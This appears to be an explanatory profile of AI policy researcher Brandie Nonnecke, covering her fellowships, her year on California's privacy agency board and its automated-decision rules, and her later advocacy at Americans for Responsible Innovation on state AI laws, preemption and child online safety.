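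*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) called for governments to make such standards mandatory and enforce them. As with platform data, Nonnecke had helped write voluntary rules and was also asking for binding ones.

She also worked with researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford on a shorter guide to generative AI for organisations. The team interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 300 people in similar jobs, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. Google, which sells generative AI, paid for the project.

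### Did the FTC and the White House cite her work?

Vo writes that the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, have cited Nonnecke's work. Vo does not name the documents or the research they cite, and no citing document has been found. The claim is unconfirmed but plausible, since Nonnecke wrote on subjects that both bodies were studying. Nonnecke met with White House officials in 2019 and 2023, but briefing officials does not show that they cited her publications.

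### Fellowships

Nonnecke's fellowship at the Aspen Tech Policy Hub is the easiest to date because it produced the Public Interest Research Alliance. The alliance's draft of November 2019 credits the hub with incubating the project, so she had begun the fellowship by then. The hub, part of the Aspen Institute, brings technology experts to the San Francisco Bay Area, trains them in how policy works and has them develop a proposal. It is modelled on Y Combinator, a programme for start-up companies.

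She was also a fellow on the World Economic Forum's council on the future of the digital economy and society, one of the Forum's expert groups on long-term questions. The Federation of American Scientists biography describes this and the Aspen fellowship as recent, and her Technology and Human Rights Fellowship at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy as current. She therefore held the Harvard fellowship after the Aspen one, probably around 2020, though the biography gives no dates.

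Her fourth fellowship was with the International Strategy Forum, a programme for emerging leaders in technology and foreign policy run by Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The date of the fellowship is uncertain.

### Honours

The organisation Women in AI Ethics put Nonnecke on its list of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" in 2021. The San Francisco Business Times gave her its INSPIRE Award in 2024.

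## What public and advocacy posts has she held since 2025?

In 2025 Nonnecke took two posts outside the university and held both for some months. She joined the board of California's privacy regulator, where she could vote on binding rules after years of writing voluntary ones. She also went to work for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

### The California privacy board

California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), now called CalPrivacy, in 2020 by passing Proposition 24. The agency writes regulations under the state's privacy laws, investigates and audits businesses, and fines those that mishandle personal information, according to CalPrivacy. One of these laws, the Delete Act, lets people tell data brokers to erase their data. A five-member board governs the agency. The governor, the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of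 the Assembly appoint its members, according to UC Law SF, a law school in San Francisco.

Speaker Robert Rivas appointed Nonnecke to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency. In CITRIS's undated *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*, she said she looked forward to working on "complex privacy issues arising from emerging technologies". She was on the board by 4 April 2025, when a transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) listed her as a member, although she did not answer that day's roll call. She answered the roll call on 1 May, according to the agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), and the agency still listed her as a member at its meeting of 26 September 2025.

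Nicole Ozer, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, took over Nonnecke's seat. According to the agency's website, Rivas appointed Ozer in December 2025, while UC Law SF dates the announcement to 12 January 2026. Both dates can be right if the agency announced the appointment some weeks later. Nonnecke therefore served for about a year at most. Smalley calls her the "outgoing" member in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board* but gives no reason for her departure.

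### The rules on automated decisions

The board's largest task that year was a package of regulations on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and "automated decision-making technology", such as software that helps a company decide whom to hire. California's privacy law told the agency to give people rights to learn about this technology and to opt out of it, but did not define the term. Much therefore depended on the definition the board chose. At the April meeting, the agency's lawyers offered three alternatives to the draft:

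- cover software that only assists a human decision, if the decision materially affects consumers;
- cover software that replaces human decision-making, which would bring California closer to European and Colorado law;
- cover only significant decisions that software makes without human oversight.

If an employer's software scores job applicants before a manager chooses among them, the broadest definition would probably cover the software, and the narrowest would not. Under the middle one, coverage would probably depend on whether the manager used real judgement or simply followed the scores.

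The agency had heard from 626 commenters. About 430 had joined a letter-writing campaign supporting the draft, roughly 165 comments came from industry, and 13 came from civil-society organisations.

Alastair Mactaggart, who had written Proposition 24, was the main opponent on the board. He warned that the draft went beyond the statute and would bring years of lawsuits. He cited the agency's own estimates that the package would cost California businesses $3.5 billion and lose the state 98,000 jobs in the early years. He also called it "a complete gift to those seeking federal preemption", the overriding of state law by federal law. Mactaggart argued that California already had other ways to regulate AI and pointed to guidelines from the governor's AI task force, in which Nonnecke had taken part. He moved to pause the work until staff had studied the legal risks. Jennifer Urban, the board's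 chair, replied that the agency's lawyers had considered those risks from the beginning.

The board did not adopt the draft as it stood. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the agency began narrowing the definitions of automated technology and "significant decisions". It also dropped behavioural advertising from the rules on automated decisions and risk assessments, and planned to simplify what businesses must report.

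The California Privacy Protection Agency's board voted unanimously to finalise the package on 24 July 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *CPPA Board Approves New Rules On Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments* (2025). The agency's transcript for that day shows all five members answering the roll call, so Nonnecke almost certainly voted yes. The final text was a compromise, so her vote is not evidence of which definition she preferred. The state's Office of Administrative Law then approved the regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026 with separate compliance dates for businesses, according to Mondaq's *A New Era of Privacy Enforcement*.

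### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded ARI in late 2023. Carson is its president and Gastfriend its executive director. They set it up as a 501(c)(4), a US non-profit that can make lobbying its main activity. ARI describes itself as bipartisan and wants policymakers to protect the public from harm without stifling innovation. Its concerns include AI's present harms, national security and emerging risks.

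According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, the group takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. This protects it from one conflict of interest, since the companies the group wants regulated cannot fund it directly. It names Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving, Inclusive Abundance Action and both of its founders among its donors but does not give amounts, so an outsider cannot tell how much it depends on any one donor.

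ARI has also expanded beyond Washington. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*, Rocco announced a dozen new staff to work on AI policy in all 50 states. Stuart Russell, Nonnecke's former co-chair at the University of California, is on ARI's board of advisers, which has no authority over the organization's decisions.

Nonnecke had joined Americans for Responsible Innovation by 20 June 2025, the date of a paper that gives her title as senior policy director. The organisation's *Team* page still gave her that title on 25 November 2026. Two biographies, one from her time at the organisation and one from NISO, a US standards organisation for libraries and publishers, call her "Senior Director of Policy", which is probably the same job.

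When she left her Berkeley posts is less clear, because ARI gives no year. She was still on the leadership team of Our Better Web in October 2024, so she probably left the university between then and the summer of 2025. She could have kept one of the posts for a time after joining ARI.

Her work for ARI overlapped with her service in California, so she was already an AI policy advocate when the privacy board voted in July. Outside work was common on the board. Urban taught at Berkeley's law school, and Mactaggart had founded a privacy advocacy group.

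### Do state AI laws put people off AI?

In her June 2025 paper, *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools*, Nonnecke challenged the argument that state regulation discourages people from using AI. She counted the AI laws in effect in each state using a tracker from the law firm Orrick. No public data show how many people use each chatbot in each state, so she used Google Trends as a substitute. It measures searches for a term as a share of all searches in a state. The state with the largest share scores 100, and a state with half that share scores 50.

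People in states with more AI laws also searched more for AI tools. The correlation was 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Google's Gemini and 0.45 for Anthropic's Claude, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of laws statistically accounts for about 18% to 21% of the variation in searches between states. With 50 states, the 95% confidence interval for the ChatGPT correlation is about 0.16 to 0.63, so the link is unlikely to be chance but could be quite weak. The Gemini and Claude results add less evidence than they seem to, because they use the same states and law counts, and people curious about one chatbot are often curious about the others.

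Nonnecke concluded that state AI laws do not hinder public interest in these tools and may help drive it. Her data cannot establish either claim. For example, a state with a large technology industry might score 70 for interest without AI laws and 65 with them, while a state with little technology industry and no AI laws scores 50. The first state would still score higher with its laws in place, even though they reduced interest.

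AI adoption could also lead to AI laws, if legislators pass them because so many of their constituents already use AI. Nonnecke offered several explanations for the pattern, including better digital infrastructure, a more active technology sector, greater use of AI in schools and public services, and public trust that comes from clear rules. Only the last explanation clearly makes the laws a cause of adoption.

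A stronger test would compare how searches changed after each state's law took effect with how they changed in similar states that had passed no law. It would also need to separate the laws by content, since a simple count gives a narrow rule on faked images the same weight as a broad one on automated decisions. The paper does weaken the cruder claim that people in states with AI laws have turned away from AI. It names California as one of the states most active on AI but does not mention that its author sat on the board of a California regulator.

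### The argument over preemption

The paper appeared while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation. California's privacy agency also opposed the moratorium, and its executive director, Tom Kemp, told the board in July that the Senate had voted it down. Debate over the moratorium continued after the vote.

Supporters of preemption worry mostly about businesses that operate in several states. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that a patchwork of state laws raises costs for small firms and might make a coffee-shop owner hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. He would still let states enforce their existing laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination. Will Rinehart similarly warned in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that badly designed state laws would create a "costly patchwork", and he urged Congress to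 look first to existing legal systems.

Nonnecke's comparison does not refute this argument, because public searches are a poor measure of what firms spend on compliance. A patchwork of laws could also do harm outside the states that pass them. If a California rule led a small Nevada firm to give up an AI tool, the loss would occur in Nevada, and comparing the two states could make California's law look harmless.

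The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* offers a more direct reply. It examined state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, found growing agreement about how to regulate AI, and suggested that the laws could serve as a template for a federal framework. If that finding is right, the laws conflict less than the word "patchwork" implies. But similar laws can still differ in their definitions and deadlines, and a company has to check each one.

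### The White House AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Nonnecke responded largely favourably in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*. She welcomed federal research into how AI models reach their outputs, because even developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. She compared the plan's proposals for testing AI to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. She also supported the plan's proposals to prepare for AI failures and to check whether advanced models could help someone design biological or chemical weapons.

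She supported tighter enforcement of the export controls that keep advanced chips from China. But she warned that the plan also promoted exports of other American technology, potentially including Nvidia's H20 chips, which are well suited to running trained models. Those exports could help China and other authoritarian governments use AI more widely.

She objected mainly to two provisions that she thought could politicise AI policy. One would let the White House budget office restrict AI-related funding for states with "onerous" AI rules. This could penalise states for stronger protections on safety, transparency or civil rights, and would put pressure on state law without formally preempting it. California's new rules on automated decisions might have counted as onerous.

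The other provision would require the government to buy large language models only from developers who could show that the models were "objective". Nonnecke saw some benefit in this, because developers would have to disclose more about how they instruct and test their models. But she worried that officials could use a vague standard to exclude companies or to discourage legitimate ethical safeguards.

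### Harm to children

In late March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta in cases about harm to minors, according to the Office of Senator Blackburn's *The Verdicts Are In* (2026). The New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by failing to build adequate safeguards against the sexual exploitation of children. Meta has to pay $375 million in the New Mexico case, according to IHRB's *Regulate companies, not children*. The California jury found that Meta had designed its products negligently and that the design was a substantial factor in causing harm.

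Nonnecke and Allie Maloney, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), discussed the verdicts in ARI's *The recent legal victories against Big Tech are promising*. Platforms usually defend themselves with Section 230, their liability shield, and the First Amendment. These plaintiffs argued that the products themselves were unsafe, regardless of what users posted on them. Nonnecke had raised this argument at Berkeley in 2024.

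She and Maloney thought the verdicts were not enough. Lawsuits come after the harm and can take years, and a higher court may overturn the result. They wanted Congress to impose a duty of care that would make platforms and AI developers put minors' safety first. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act included such a duty, but the House version did not.

A federal duty would be more predictable than a series of lawsuits, but it would not remove every obstacle the plaintiffs faced. Congress can amend Section 230 but cannot override the First Amendment by statute, so companies could still argue that a recommendation algorithm is protected editorial judgement. Nonnecke and Maloney acknowledge that courts have divided on that argument.

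### ARI's plan for federal rules

Nonnecke's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), set out its position on federal law in a 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Iskandar Haykel and Morgan Plummer wrote it, so it is evidence of ARI's position but not necessarily of Nonnecke's own views.

The plan would apply only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum safety standards for these developers and examine whether they complied. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and report any major change within four business days. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered an ARI proposal for such disclosures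 in October. In an emergency, the government could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

Haykel and Plummer accept a limited form of preemption. A developer that obeyed the federal rule would also satisfy a state rule on the same conduct, provided that the federal rule was at least as protective. If a state required an annual safety report and the federal government required an equivalent one every quarter, the quarterly reports would satisfy both. If the state required monthly reports, the developer would still have to file them. The plan would spare companies some duplicate work, but states could still set different rules above the federal minimum, which many supporters of preemption want to prevent.
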